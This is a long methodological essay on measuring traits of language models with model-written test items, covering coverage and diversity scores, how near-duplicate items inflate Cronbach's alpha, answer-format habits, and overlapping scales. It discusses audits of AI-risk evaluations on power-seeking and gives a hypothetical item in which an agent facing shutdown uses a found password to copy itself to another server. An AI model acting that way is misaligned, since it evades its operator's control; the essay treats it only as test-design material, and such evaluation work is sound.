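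The researcher can set the threshold by labeling pairs of items, as for duplicates, but with a looser rule. To count as a match, two items only need to test the same component in a similar situation, even if a realistic model could answer them differently.

Suppose 44 of 60 reference items have a close neighbor. Coverage is then 73%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 16 unmatched items are more useful than the percentage because they show what is missing. If nine of them are about claiming to have run a check that never happened, the grid needs a new row for that behavior.

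This measure is hard to inflate because rewording an item, or adding one about an unrelated subject, will rarely match a new reference item. But adding items can raise the number of matches and never lower it, so the researcher should compare drafts of equal size.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, define a version of coverage without a fixed threshold. Each reference item gets its own radius, the distance to its kth nearest neighbor among the other reference items, and counts as covered if any generated item lies within that radius. With N reference items and M generated ones drawn from the same distribution, the expected coverage is

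1 − [(N − 1) × ... × (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) × ... × (M + N − k)].

With 50 generated items and 50 reference items, the expected coverage is 0.97 at k = 5 but only 0.51 at k = 1, so a coverage of 50% could be poor or perfect, depending on k. With 200 generated items and 50 reference items, the expected coverage at k = 1 rises to 0.80.

Naeem and colleagues developed the measure for images and chose k = 5 for sets of 10,000. The measure is less suitable for a small pool of trait items. If only one reference item is about false claims of having run a check, its fifth nearest neighbor must be about something else. The radius will then be large, and a generated item about something else could count as covering it. A fixed threshold avoids this problem.

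Both versions depend on the quality of the reference pool. If its writers also thought mostly of confessions at work, coverage would be high even though the scale was narrow. A second language model is a weak source of reference items because, as Jiang and colleagues found, different models often produce the same ideas. The researcher should also read the generated items that have no close reference item. Some will be off topic, but others may be good ideas that the reference writers missed.

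### Diversity scores

Some measures use only the items, which contain no information about what the researcher left out. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (2025) suggests that language models could find both redundancies and gaps "through purely algorithmic means," which is too optimistic about gaps if the program has only the items. These measures can still help to compare two drafts of the same scale.

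The easiest to interpret comes from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*. It estimates how many completely different items would be as diverse as the set. The program puts the similarity of every pair of the n items in a table K, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself, and divides the table by n. It then computes the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and describe how the content is distributed over independent directions. The score is

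Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

If no two items have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1.

Take twelve items in three groups of four, with a similarity of 0.9 within groups and 0.3 between them. One eigenvalue reflects what all twelve items share. It is the sum of any row of K divided by 12, or (1 + 3 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3) / 12 = 0.508. Two more reflect the differences between groups, and nine small ones reflect the differences within groups. The table compares this set with twelve items that all have a similarity of 0.3 to each other:

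| Twelve items | Eigenvalues | −Σ λ log λ | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups of four | 0.508; 0.208 (two); 0.0083 (nine) | 1.357 | 3.9 |
| No groups | 0.358; 0.058 (eleven) | 2.191 | 8.9 |

The grouped set is about as diverse as four completely different items. Its score is above 3 mainly because the rewordings within each group are not identical. With exact copies, it would be 2.8. The ungrouped set scores less than 12 because even its distinct items have a similarity of 0.3. Embeddings of items about one trait will usually be somewhat similar, so the score is not a literal count of ideas. Scores are best compared between sets of the same size, using the same embedding model.

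A simpler measure, also used in the verbalized sampling experiments, is the average distance between items (1 minus the average similarity). It is about 30% higher for the ungrouped set (0.70) than for the grouped one (0.54), while the Vendi score more than doubles. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, advise against using the average distance. They tested whether 21 measures could correctly rank sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over them, or how unrelated the topics were. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the true order, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, had 0.88.

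No measure responded to only one of the three changes, so a higher score could mean that a draft has more topics or just a better balance. Su and colleagues also found that results can depend on the embedding model. Their sets differ greatly from a scale of 30 statements about a single trait, where the differences in content are much finer.

Two more measures come from a 2024 audit by Dev and colleagues, *Improving model written evals for AI safety benchmarking*. The Normalized Volume Ratio measures how far the items spread. For each of the d numbers in the embedding, the program finds the range rᵢ, the difference between the highest and lowest value among the items. As Dev and colleagues describe it, the ratio compares the product of these ranges with the largest possible product, 2 to the power of d, on a logarithmic scale where the smallest range sets the zero point:

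Normalized Volume Ratio = Σ log(rᵢ / r_min) / (d × log(2 / r_min)).

The ratio depends only on the highest and lowest values, so a hundred extra copies of an item leave it unchanged, but one off-topic item can raise it. Because of its zero point, the ratio can also fall when the items become more spread out. For example, two numbers with ranges of 0.2 and 0.4 give a ratio of 0.15, but if the smaller range grows to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.

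The Embedding Diversity Entropy measures how evenly the items vary in different directions. The program subtracts the average embedding from each item's, computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and divides each by their sum to get the shares pᵢ. Then

Embedding Diversity Entropy = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log d.

This entropy resembles the logarithm of a Vendi score, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. If every item moved halfway towards the average, the shares would stay the same, so a wide set and a narrow one of the same shape have the same entropy. The highest value it can reach also depends on the number of items. With 180 items and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, it can't exceed 0.75.

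### Variety of style

A generator can raise a diversity score by writing the same ideas in more styles. In the grouped example, suppose it rewrites the items in each group as a mix of blunt questions, long stories, formal memos and casual chats. If this lowers the similarity within groups from 0.9 to 0.7, the Vendi score rises from 3.9 to 5.9, although the set still contains only three ideas.

An experiment with a small embedding model suggests that such a drop is realistic. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, had a language model rewrite short texts in two ways. One version kept every fact but changed the style and length, while the other kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact, such as replacing magnesium with beryllium. Average similarity to the original was 0.83 for the restyled version and 0.99 for the version with the wrong fact. The version with the wrong fact was closer to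 the original in 99.6% of 8,327 cases.

The restyled texts were about five times as long as the originals on average, and the gap was larger for longer rewrites. The gap was still 0.12 in the quarter of rewrites with the least added length, but it might be smaller for items of equal length. Training the model specifically to ignore style helped, but it still placed the correct version closer in only 29% of cases.

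The researcher can measure style separately. *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. The Vendi scores for meaning were similar, at 89.0 for people and 83.8 for the models. With an embedding model trained to represent style, the scores were 3.3 for people and 1.57 for the models. If a new draft scores higher on both, part of the apparent gain in meaning may come from style. A better check is to compute the score on short summaries of what each item tests, because the summaries remove most of the style.

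Some variety in style is useful, since a model's answer shouldn't depend on whether a question is formal. But it doesn't make up for missing content. For example, twenty items about confession at work, each written in a different style, wouldn't measure how a model expresses doubt.

### The audit of the advanced-risk questions

Dev and colleagues examined the multiple-choice questions about advanced AI risks that Perez and colleagues published. The roughly 24,500 questions fall into 16 categories, such as a model's desire for power and its willingness to cooperate with copies of itself. People wrote about a third of the questions and a model wrote the rest, so human-written and model-written questions can be compared for the same trait.

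Some questions appeared ten or more times. A language-model judge that graded each question separately still gave the model-written questions a higher average quality score than the human-written ones, 8.1 against 7.2 out of 10.

The two sets also looked very different in embedding space. On the power-seeking questions, a simple classifier could distinguish human-written from model-written ones with 99% accuracy. This figure doesn't measure how much the content differed, because the classifier could have relied on formatting alone. The human-written questions had consistent labels and ended with "Answer:", while the model-written ones had irregular headings and never ended that way. The topics may also have differed, since a language model that compared samples listed topics among the differences, along with formality and readability.

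Models also answered the sets differently. Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, which was the largest gap. Across all 16 categories, the gap averaged 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

A difference in coverage could produce such a gap. If the questions in one set are about seizing control and those in the other are about accepting a seat on a committee, a model could reasonably refuse the first and accept the second. But Dev and colleagues also found hints in some answer choices, missing questions, and an inverted answer key for the whole power-seeking category. If the 88% was scored with the inverted key, the corrected figure would be 12%, and the gap would shrink from 63 points to 13 and reverse direction. Differences in wording and format could also contribute, as could repeated questions,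 which count several times in the average.

Dev and colleagues had newer models write replacement questions. The gap fell to 2 or 3 points, but only when the prompt included topics extracted from the human-written questions. This is the best evidence that content caused part of the gap, but it isn't conclusive, because the generator and the format also changed. The researchers left these topics out of their final sets because they did not think the human-written questions covered each trait completely.

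To vary the final sets, they requested questions in batches of 40 and added one of 15 variant prompts, chosen at random, to each request. The variants included a yes-or-no question, a long and complex setup, a particular historical period, a professional role and a moral dilemma. Most of these change the form or the setting. They would fill columns rather than rows in a content grid, because none of them targets a different component of power-seeking, such as gaining resources or avoiding oversight.

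The measured effect on diversity was small and mixed. With about 180 questions per category in both the old and the new sets, the Normalized Volume Ratio rose by 2.9% on average and the Embedding Diversity Entropy fell by 1%. Some categories became more diverse and others less. Dev and colleagues suggest they may have used too few variants, or examples that were too similar. Their quality filter, which discarded questions scoring below 7, may also have removed unusual ones.

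They call the two measures a first attempt and write that they are "not confident that they are good metrics". That caution is justified and applies to the small changes in both directions. Neither measure can detect whether a set gained a missing component, so the results don't show that the variant prompts failed to improve coverage.

### Material that generators skip

Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Study Reconsidered* why combining several different prompts may not be enough to fill a gap in coverage. They studied models that write questions and other requests about documents, where coverage is easier to measure than for a trait because the source text is fixed. Two Qwen3 models wrote between about 4,000 and 65,000 requests for each of three document collections, using five kinds of prompt, such as factual questions, summaries and creative tasks. The larger model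 also marked the passages needed to answer each request.

The requests covered 93% to 94% of the shortest collection and 76% to 86% of the two longer ones. Early requests provided most of this coverage, and later ones mostly returned to passages that were already covered. Even within one kind of prompt, many passages had either no requests or at least five.

Different prompts also favored the same passages. For pairs of prompts, Alimaskina and colleagues divided the amount of text both covered by the amount at least one covered. This ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.68 for the shortest collection and 0.39 to 0.46 for the longer ones. Chance alone would produce less overlap. If five prompts had each covered the same amount of text independently and together reached 93% to 94% of the shortest collection, the expected ratio would be only about 0.27. For the longer collections, it would be below 0.2.

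The generators' choices depended partly on presentation. When the researchers put a banner reading "MOST IMPORTANT PASSAGE IN THIS EXCERPT" above a paragraph that had attracted little attention, the share of questions about it rose from 25.2% to 36.3%. A trait description that puts one component in a heading or gives it a vivid example could similarly increase the share of items about that component.

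The most effective remedy was to choose the target for the generator. To test this, the researchers inserted a block of meaningless web-page code into the documents and counted how many questions were about it, averaged over six generators:

| Method | Shortest collection | Medical records | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompts | 85.3% | 52.6% | 61.8% |
| Four different questions per call | 75.4% | 32.1% | 42.8% |
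| One assigned sentence per question | 52.9% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

Asking for different questions helped, but assigning a sentence helped much more. The test measured how well each method avoided a distraction, so it is only indirect evidence about coverage.

For a trait test, the researcher can similarly request items for one cell of the content grid at a time, including cells that the generator would rarely choose. Requests for single cells can miss dilemmas that involve two components, just as questions about assigned sentences can miss connections between distant parts of a document. For example, an assistant might have to reveal a user's lie to correct its own mistake. The researcher would have to request such combinations separately.

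## Why repeated items make a test look more reliable

Researchers commonly expect a scale to have an alpha of at least 0.7. Because near-duplicate items raise alpha, a repetitive scale can have a higher alpha than a varied one while measuring the trait less well.

### How rewordings raise alpha

The standardized form of Cronbach's alpha depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between pairs of items, r:

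alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Suppose a scale for deference to users has 20 items that express five ideas, each in four wordings. Across models, items that express the same idea correlate at 0.8, and items that express different ideas correlate at 0.2. Of the 190 pairs of items, 30 share an idea and 160 do not, so the average correlation is (30 × 0.8 + 160 × 0.2) / 190, or 0.295. Alpha is then 0.89. If the 20 items expressed 20 different ideas and every pair correlated at 0.2, alpha would be 0.83.

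The repetitive scale has the higher alpha, but its score depends less on deference. Give every item a variance of 1. Deference, which all the items share, supplies 0.2 of that variance. The idea behind the item's duplicate group supplies 0.6, and the remaining 0.2 comes from the particular wording and from noise. When the researcher adds up the 20 items, the variance of the total is the sum over all 400 combinations of two items, counting each item with itself:

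- Deference contributes 0.2 to all 400 combinations, or 80.
- The five ideas contribute 0.6 to the 16 combinations within each group, or 48.
- Wording and noise contribute 0.2 for each item, or 4.

Deference therefore supplies 80 of 132, or 0.61 of the score variance. About six distinct items correlating at 0.2 would do as well. Further rewordings hardly help:

| Scale | Items | Alpha | Share of score variance from deference |
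|---|---|---|---|
| Five ideas, one wording each | 5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Five ideas, four wordings each | 20 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Five ideas, 20 wordings each | 100 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Twenty ideas, one wording each | 20 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

With enough wordings, alpha approaches 1, but the share from deference can't exceed 0.625 because the score still depends on the same five ideas.

Repeated items make a test look more reliable because alpha is the mean of all possible split-half coefficients, as Cronbach (1951) showed in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*. To get one coefficient, a researcher divides the items into two halves, scores each half, and uses the agreement between them to estimate the reliability of the whole test. The result depends on the split. Cronbach computed all 126 coefficients for a real ten-item morale scale, and they ranged from 0.61 to 0.80.

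The deference scale has a split-half reliability of 0.97 when each half contains two wordings of every idea, because both halves then cover the same five ideas. The reliability falls to 0.68 when the split separates the ideas as far as possible. Most splits put some wordings of the same idea in both halves, so the halves' scores agree partly because their items repeat each other.

The right figure depends on what the score should predict. Its expected correlation is 0.97 with a second scale that rewords the same five ideas, and 0.61 with a second scale built the same way from five new ideas about deference. A researcher who wants to draw conclusions about deference in general needs the second figure.

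This also explains how some critics can say alpha is too low and others that it is too high. *Thanks coefficient alpha, we'll take it from here* (2018) argues that the assumptions behind alpha often fail in ways that make a measure look less reliable than it is. That happens here if reliability means getting the same result from the same five ideas, because alpha is 0.89 and reliability in that sense is 0.97. But 0.89 is far too high as a measure of how much the score depends on deference.

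The problem can't be detected from the value of alpha alone. If all 20 items correlated at 0.295, alpha would again be 0.89, but deference would then account for 0.89 of the variance. *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness* argues more generally that alpha is unrelated to a test's internal structure.

### Scoring by duplicate group

Cronbach's own advice was to divide a test into its distinct parts before applying the formula. For a repetitive scale, the researcher can average each model's answers within each duplicate group and compute alpha over the averages. In the example, each group average has a variance of (1 + 3 × 0.8) / 4, or 0.85, and any two have a covariance of 0.2. Their correlation is 0.2 / 0.85, or 0.235, and with k = 5 the formula gives

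alpha = 5 × 0.235 / (1 + 4 × 0.235) = 0.61,

which is the share of the variance that comes from deference. Anyone who reports alpha for a scale with near-duplicates should report this figure beside the usual one.

The calculation works only if the groups are reasonably complete. If a program splits each group of four wordings into two pairs, alpha over the ten averages is 0.81, which is still much too high. Grouping items that aren't duplicates does less harm. If a researcher divides 20 distinct items that all correlate at 0.2 into five arbitrary groups of four, alpha over the averages is still 0.83. Researchers should therefore group doubtful pairs together for this calculation, but be more cautious about calling them duplicates when deleting items.

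Alpha must also be calculated for the score that is reported. Suppose one idea appears in 16 wordings and four others appear once each, with the same correlations as before. Alpha over the 20 items is 0.96, but deference accounts for only 0.33 of the variance in a plain total. If the researcher instead averages the items within each group and weights the five groups equally, deference accounts for 0.57 of the variance, and alpha over the groups is also 0.57. This alpha describes the equally weighted score, so reporting it with a plain total would be misleading.

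With groups of different sizes, the averages have different variances. Cortina (1993) explains that standardized alpha is appropriate only if the researcher adds up standardized scores. For unstandardized averages, the original formula applies:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the k variances / variance of the total).

The researcher should form the groups from the items' text, not from the answers. Grouping the items that correlate most leaves the lowest correlations between groups, which makes alpha too low. With five groups and 56 models, a 95% confidence interval around an alpha of 0.61 would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.75. The correlation between groups must come from the trait, but a shared answer format can also produce it.

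### An old dispute about redundancy

Psychologists were arguing about very similar test items long before language models wrote any. In 1954, Jane Loevinger pointed out that raising the correlations among a test's items makes the test worse past a certain level. She called this the attenuation paradox. It is a paradox because measurement error weakens, or attenuates, the correlation between a test and anything else, so a more consistent test should be a better measure.

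Suppose a test has 20 yes-or-no items, half the models answer yes to each item, and the trait has a bell-shaped distribution. If the items correlate at 0.2, alpha is 0.83 and the total score correlates with the trait at about 0.91. If the items correlate perfectly, alpha rises to 1, but every model scores either 0 or 20. The test then only divides the models into two groups, so its correlation with the trait falls to 0.80.

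Tucker (1946) had already worked through such cases in *Maximum Validity of a Test with Equivalent Items*. He found it "amazing" that such low item reliabilities gave the best measurement, as *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox* recounts, but he still thought it safer for them to be too high than too low. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied to Loevinger that the usual correlation coefficient is the wrong one for this question. With a coefficient that allows for curved relationships, the paradox remains but covers a smaller range of cases. The paradox was also unlikely to arise in most human tests, because Cronbach put the usual correlation between items below 0.30.

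Loevinger's paradox can arise even when every item measures only the trait. Raymond Cattell's objection was that each item also measures something specific that the others don't. Ordinarily these specific parts have little influence on the total. But if a researcher writes the same item many times, all the copies share its specific part, and a factor analysis can show that part as a trait. Cattell called this a "bloated specific". Each of the five repeated ideas in the deference scale is an example.

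In *Does item homogeneity indicate internal consistency or item redundancy in psychometric scales?*, Boyle (1991) called the term "internal consistency" a misnomer, because a high value may simply mean that the researcher has rephrased one item several times.

In 1995, Lee Anna Clark and David Watson recommended looking at the average correlation between items instead of alpha, since adding items doesn't automatically raise the average. They suggested a range of 0.15 to 0.50, with the low end for broad traits such as extraversion and the high end for narrow ones such as talkativeness. They also advised checking that the individual correlations are close to the average. The deference scale shows why this second check is needed. Its average of 0.295 is within the range, but every individual correlation is either 0.2 or 0.8.

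### When similar items are justified

Clark and Watson's higher range for narrow traits partly justifies using similar items. If the trait is withdrawing a correct answer when a user objects, every item has to describe a user who objects to a correct answer. Four wordings of that idea that correlate with one another at 0.8 have an alpha of 0.94. That figure is fine if the researcher claims to measure only this behavior, but it is misleading if the researcher calls the same four items a scale of deference, which is a broader trait.

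Another defense of repetition is that it averages out noise. Cronbach gave the example of testing whether people can hear a small difference in pitch. Any single answer may be a lucky guess, so the best test presents the same difference many times. He also noted that every repeated question takes time from one that could have provided new information.

Repetition helps more when answers are noisier. In the deference scale, going from one wording per idea to four raised the trait's share only from 0.56 to 0.61, because most of the remaining variance in the total came from the five ideas themselves. If two wordings of the same idea correlate at only 0.3, so that an item's own noise and wording make up 0.7 of its variance, four wordings per idea raise the share from 0.56 to 0.78, close to the 0.83 for 20 distinct items. Alpha is then 0.85, so it overstates the trait's share by much less than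 before.

This defense is weaker for language models than for people. A person who sees the same question ten times will remember the earlier answers, so a psychologist has to reword it. With a model, a researcher can ask the identical question in ten fresh conversations and average the answers, which reduces the randomness of sampling without adding any items. Rewordings still help average out the effects of a particular phrasing, but the researcher has to treat them as versions of one item.

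One experiment might seem to support high consistency more directly. In *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, Lim, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models write items for the Big Five, ten basic values and 24 character strengths. For each of the three sets, the models wrote four times as many items as an established questionnaire contains. To choose the best items, the researchers had a model answer as 500 invented people. Each prompt stated that the person valued the trait and added a circumstance that might lead such a person to answer differently, such as an organized person's preference for flexible roles. The researchers kept the items whose answers correlated most strongly with scores on the established questionnaire.

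About 77 real people per survey then answered all the items. For each item, Lim and colleagues computed its convergent validity, meaning the correlation between people's answers and their scores on the established questionnaire. The table gives average validity followed by alpha:

| Set of items | Big Five | Basic values | Character strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.55, 0.85 | 0.26, 0.58 | 0.49, 0.68 |
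| Chosen with invented people | 0.63, 0.90 | 0.31, 0.76 | 0.59, 0.80 |
| Best possible choice | 0.69, 0.92 | 0.43, 0.72 | 0.66, 0.84 |
| Established questionnaire | 0.66, 0.84 | 0.61, 0.71 | 0.77, 0.76 |

The second row uses circumstances that the model invented freely from the trait's definition, one of several methods tested. The third row shows the generated items with the highest validity in the real answers.

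Lim and colleagues conclude that alpha tends to rise with validity. This is partly unavoidable, because items that each correlate strongly with the same score will usually correlate with each other. For basic values, however, the best possible set of items had higher validity but lower alpha than the set chosen with invented people. The established questionnaires also had high validity and a fairly low alpha, though this comparison favors them because each of their items counts towards the score it is compared with.

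The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a high alpha is bad. But it doesn't show that repetition is harmless, because Lim and colleagues did not count near-duplicates. Their selection method would also tend to keep near-duplicates, since two wordings of a good item should both correlate well with the established questionnaire.

### Checking the answers with residual correlations

Two items can look alike to a person or a program and still get different answers from models. To tell whether two items repeat each other, a researcher needs the residual correlation between their answers, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for the trait. The raw correlation isn't enough, because any two items about the same trait should correlate.

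To compute the residual correlation of two items, the researcher estimates each model's level of the trait, predicts its answers to both items from that level, and subtracts each prediction from the actual answer. The residual correlation is the correlation between these differences across models. In the deference scale, the trait explains 0.2 of each item's variance and produces a correlation of 0.2 between any two items. Two wordings of the same idea correlate at 0.8, so their residual correlation is (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.75, compared with 0 for items from different groups.

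If two items with similar texts have a residual correlation near zero, models distinguish between them, which is a reason to keep both. A high residual correlation between items with different texts means they share something besides the trait, such as a setting, template or answer format. With 56 models, the standard error of each correlation is about 0.13, so a single pair is weak evidence. Comparing the average for all suspected duplicates with the average for other pairs in the same scale gives stronger evidence.

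Estimating the trait from all the items can hide repetition. If 16 of 20 items reword one idea, the estimate will probably measure that idea rather than the trait. The duplicates will then have small residual correlations, and the four distinct items will seem to fit badly. Estimating the trait from one item per suspected group of duplicates avoids this.

Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026), in *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, used residual correlations to compare three measures of similarity between texts. Their data were 35,278 people's answers to a 36-item questionnaire about romantic relationships. For the first measure, Claude Sonnet 4 rated every pair of items on three aspects of structure, such as sentence form, and three aspects of meaning, such as theme and emotional tone. Meaning counted for 70% of the total. The other two measures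 were BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and cosine similarity.

The language model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the residual correlations, compared with 0.06 for cosine similarity and −0.10 for BLEU. Huang and colleagues call this strong evidence for the ratings, because residual correlations are noisy and no measure could match them perfectly.

At least part of the 0.50 has a simpler explanation. The questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety about being abandoned and avoidance of closeness, but the published estimates look like those of a model with only one. Nearly all the avoidance items are strongly related to the fitted trait, while all the anxiety items are only weakly related to it, many at the lowest value the researchers allowed, so the fitted trait is essentially avoidance. The shared variation in people's answers to the anxiety items then remains in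 the residuals, and a rater could do well just by noticing which items are about anxiety.

The ratings do separate the traits. When Huang and colleagues sorted the items into four clusters by rated similarity, two clusters contained only anxiety items and two only avoidance items. In one avoidance cluster, agreeing with any item indicates avoidance, and in the other it indicates the opposite. The second cluster includes "I turn to my partner for many things", which is missing from the researchers' list of reverse-scored items. This may be why the item fitted the model so badly.

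A fairer test would fit both traits, or compare only pairs that measure the same trait in the same scoring direction. The result for cosine similarity is also weak evidence about embeddings, because the researchers computed it from word counts. The study makes it plausible that a language model can predict which items people answer similarly. It is still unknown whether a model can do so within a single trait, or for answers from other models.

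### Repeated answer formats

Items with nothing in common except their answer format can also correlate. Some models tend to choose high numbers on a rating scale regardless of the statement, and others low ones. If agreement always raises the trait score, these tendencies look like differences in the trait.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured the size of this effect. They gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks, five for the Big Five traits and 24 for willingness to take risks. Some had no reverse-keyed items, and others had half their items reverse-keyed. For the tasks, reversing meant changing whether the risky choice was option A or option B.

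Their method treats each answer as a combination of trait, habit and noise. On a scale from 1 to 5, the midpoint is 3. A strong trait raises the answers to ordinary items and lowers the answers to reverse-keyed ones, while a habit of choosing high numbers raises both. The researchers can therefore separate them:

trait = 3 + (ordinary average − reverse-keyed average) / 2

habit = (ordinary average + reverse-keyed average) / 2 − 3.

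Suppose a model averages 4.2 on ordinary neuroticism items such as "I worry about things" and 3.6 on reverse-keyed items such as "I keep my cool". Its trait estimate is 3.3, close to the middle, and its habit of choosing high ratings raises both averages by 0.9 points. With only the ordinary items, it would have seemed highly neurotic.

If models differ mostly in the trait, those with high averages on ordinary items should have low averages on reverse-keyed ones. The correlation between the two averages was between −0.69 and −0.82 for 20,993 people, depending on the trait, but between +0.61 and +0.81 for the models. Meyer and colleagues estimated that habit accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

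The models' answers were less consistent when more of the items were reverse-keyed. Across the 29 scales and tasks, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the average correlation between items was −0.95, compared with −0.41 for people. With few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers correlated at 0.61 on average, and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. That average correlation is twice the level Cronbach considered usual, so the attenuation paradox may matter more for models than it did for people. When half the items were reverse-keyed, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was sometimes negative.

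An invented scale shows how this happens. Suppose models' answers to 20 items depend only on habit and noise and correlate at 0.6 before scoring. Reversing the scores of some items makes their correlations with the others negative:

| Reverse-keyed items | Average correlation after scoring | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 10 of 20 | −0.03 | −1.58 |

A scale that measures only an answering habit can pass the usual reliability minimum of 0.7 even if a quarter of its items are reverse-keyed. The sets that Perez and colleagues published have roughly equal numbers of items keyed in each direction, which protects them from this problem.

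Meyer and colleagues presented the questions in ten ways, and the pattern held in all of them. It also held for smaller and larger open models, and difficulty with negation did not explain it. The ten proprietary models had weaker habits than the open ones on average, though still stronger than people's. The habits went in both directions, so a general tendency to agree with users can't be the whole cause.

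The finding applies to models in their default state answering questionnaires and tasks made for people. Such models may differ little in traits like neuroticism, so habit would be the main difference between them. Hunter and colleagues pushed their models towards particular traits, so trait differences should account for more of the variation among those models. Meyer and colleagues also tested too few proprietary models to say much about how the best ones compare.

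Scoring by duplicate group doesn't remove a response habit that the groups share. In the deference scale, if agreement always counts as deference, the correlation of 0.2 between groups could come entirely from a habit of agreeing. Balancing the scoring direction within each group, for instance with two ordinary and two reverse-keyed wordings of each idea, cancels the habit out of every group average. For multiple-choice items, the deferential answer should be option A half the time and option B the other half.

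Balanced groups also help the researcher tell repeated content from repeated format. After reversing the scores, the researcher can compare pairs that express the same idea but are scored in opposite directions. These pairs will correlate positively, like pairs scored in the same direction, if the idea determines the answers, and negatively if habit does. Models don't always treat a statement and its reversal as opposites, so a correlation near zero is harder to interpret.

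### Recognizing what a question measures

A model may also answer consistently because it recognizes which trait an item is about. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* examines this with eight open models and two well-known questionnaires, one on ten basic values and one on the Big Five. Alpha compares items across many models, while the paper measures how similarly a single model scores items about the same trait. Its measure is the proportion of the variation in a model's item scores that depends on which trait the item belongs to.

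On the questionnaires, that proportion averaged 0.53 for values and 0.49 for the Big Five, compared with 0.23 and 0.09 expected by chance. The researchers then looked for the same consistency in more realistic situations, using 104 real requests for advice or information. Each request had five possible replies that earlier human ratings had linked to particular traits, and the researchers computed the probability each model assigned to each reply. For these replies, the proportion was no higher than chance.

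This comparison is weaker than it looks because the main score adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a reply, so longer replies generally score lower whatever trait they express. Differences in length could therefore hide a real tendency. When the researchers replaced the models' scores with people's ratings of the same replies, they found some consistency for values, so the replies themselves did not cause the lack of consistency in the models' scores.

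The better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers rewrote all 84 questionnaire items to make the trait less obvious. Models could usually tell which trait an original item measured, and the researchers suspected that obvious words revealed it. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". For the Big Five, the proportion fell from 0.49 to 0.24, and it fell in all eight models. For values, it fell only from 0.53 to 0.43, and it fell in five of the eight models, which could be chance.

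Recognition is a plausible cause, but the rewriting also changed the items in other ways. Specific descriptions of behavior share fewer words with each other than general trait descriptions do, and they may describe more extreme behavior. Two rewritten items about extraversion could get different answers because they now cover different things. In that case, the original consistency came partly from repeated content.

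The researchers also compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised the average proportion from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original values questionnaire but made almost no difference on the rewritten one. This suggests that tuned models answer more consistently when the items make clear which value is at issue. The effect of tuning was smaller on the rewritten items in all four pairs, but four pairs are too few to rule out chance, and no similar pattern appeared for the Big Five.

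Model-written items are likely to contain obvious cues, because generators work from a description of the trait and may repeat words from that description. The items can then be consistent even if none of them are near-duplicates and half are reverse-keyed. To test for this, a researcher can rewrite each item without the trait's name or close synonyms, keeping the situation and the choice the same. If alpha is much lower for the rewritten items, some of the original consistency probably came from the wording.

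## When tests of different traits contain the same content

Near-duplicate items within one scale raise its alpha. When they are spread over two scales, they make the two trait scores correlate, and a researcher may mistake that correlation for a fact about models. Psychologists call this the jangle fallacy, which means treating two measures of the same thing as different because they have different names.

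### How two scales come to overlap

In the simplest case, two scales contain the same question in different words. A scale for deference to users might include "I change my answer when a user says it is wrong," and a scale for agreeableness might include "I give in when someone tells me I am mistaken." A model that agrees with one statement will usually agree with the other, so it gains a point on both traits.

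Two scales can also score the same scenario under different trait names. Suppose an AI agent learns that its operator will shut it down at midnight, and it finds a password that would let it copy itself to another server. The self-preservation item is scored on whether the agent copies itself, and the power-seeking item on whether it uses the password without permission. The agent can't copy itself without using the password, so one decision largely determines both scores.

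Finally, questions about different traits can overlap because agreeing with any of them makes the respondent look good. "I stay patient when a user repeats a question" measures patience, and "I give credit to the people whose work I use" measures fairness. The statements are about different subjects, but a model that tends to describe itself favorably will agree with both. If models differ in this tendency, their patience and fairness scores will correlate for that reason alone. A search for similar texts will find repeated questions and usually repeated scenarios, but not questions that share only a flattering answer.

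### A correlation between unrelated traits

Suppose deference and caution are unrelated, and each has a scale of ten items. The generator has interpreted caution partly as avoiding arguments, so five items in each scale are about giving way to a user who insists. Give every item a variance of 1. The trait supplies 0.2 of it. In the five items about giving way, this shared content supplies another 0.6, and the rest comes from wording and noise. When the researcher adds up the ten items of either scale, the variance of the total has three parts:

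- The trait contributes 0.2 to all 100 combinations of two items, or 20.
- The shared content contributes 0.6 to 25 combinations, or 15.
- Wording and noise contribute 0.2 for each of five items and 0.8 for each of the others, or 5.

The total score on each scale has a variance of 40. The two scales share only the content about giving way, which adds 0.6 to the covariance for each of the 25 pairs of items from different scales. The covariance between the total scores is therefore 15, and the correlation is 15/40, or 0.375.

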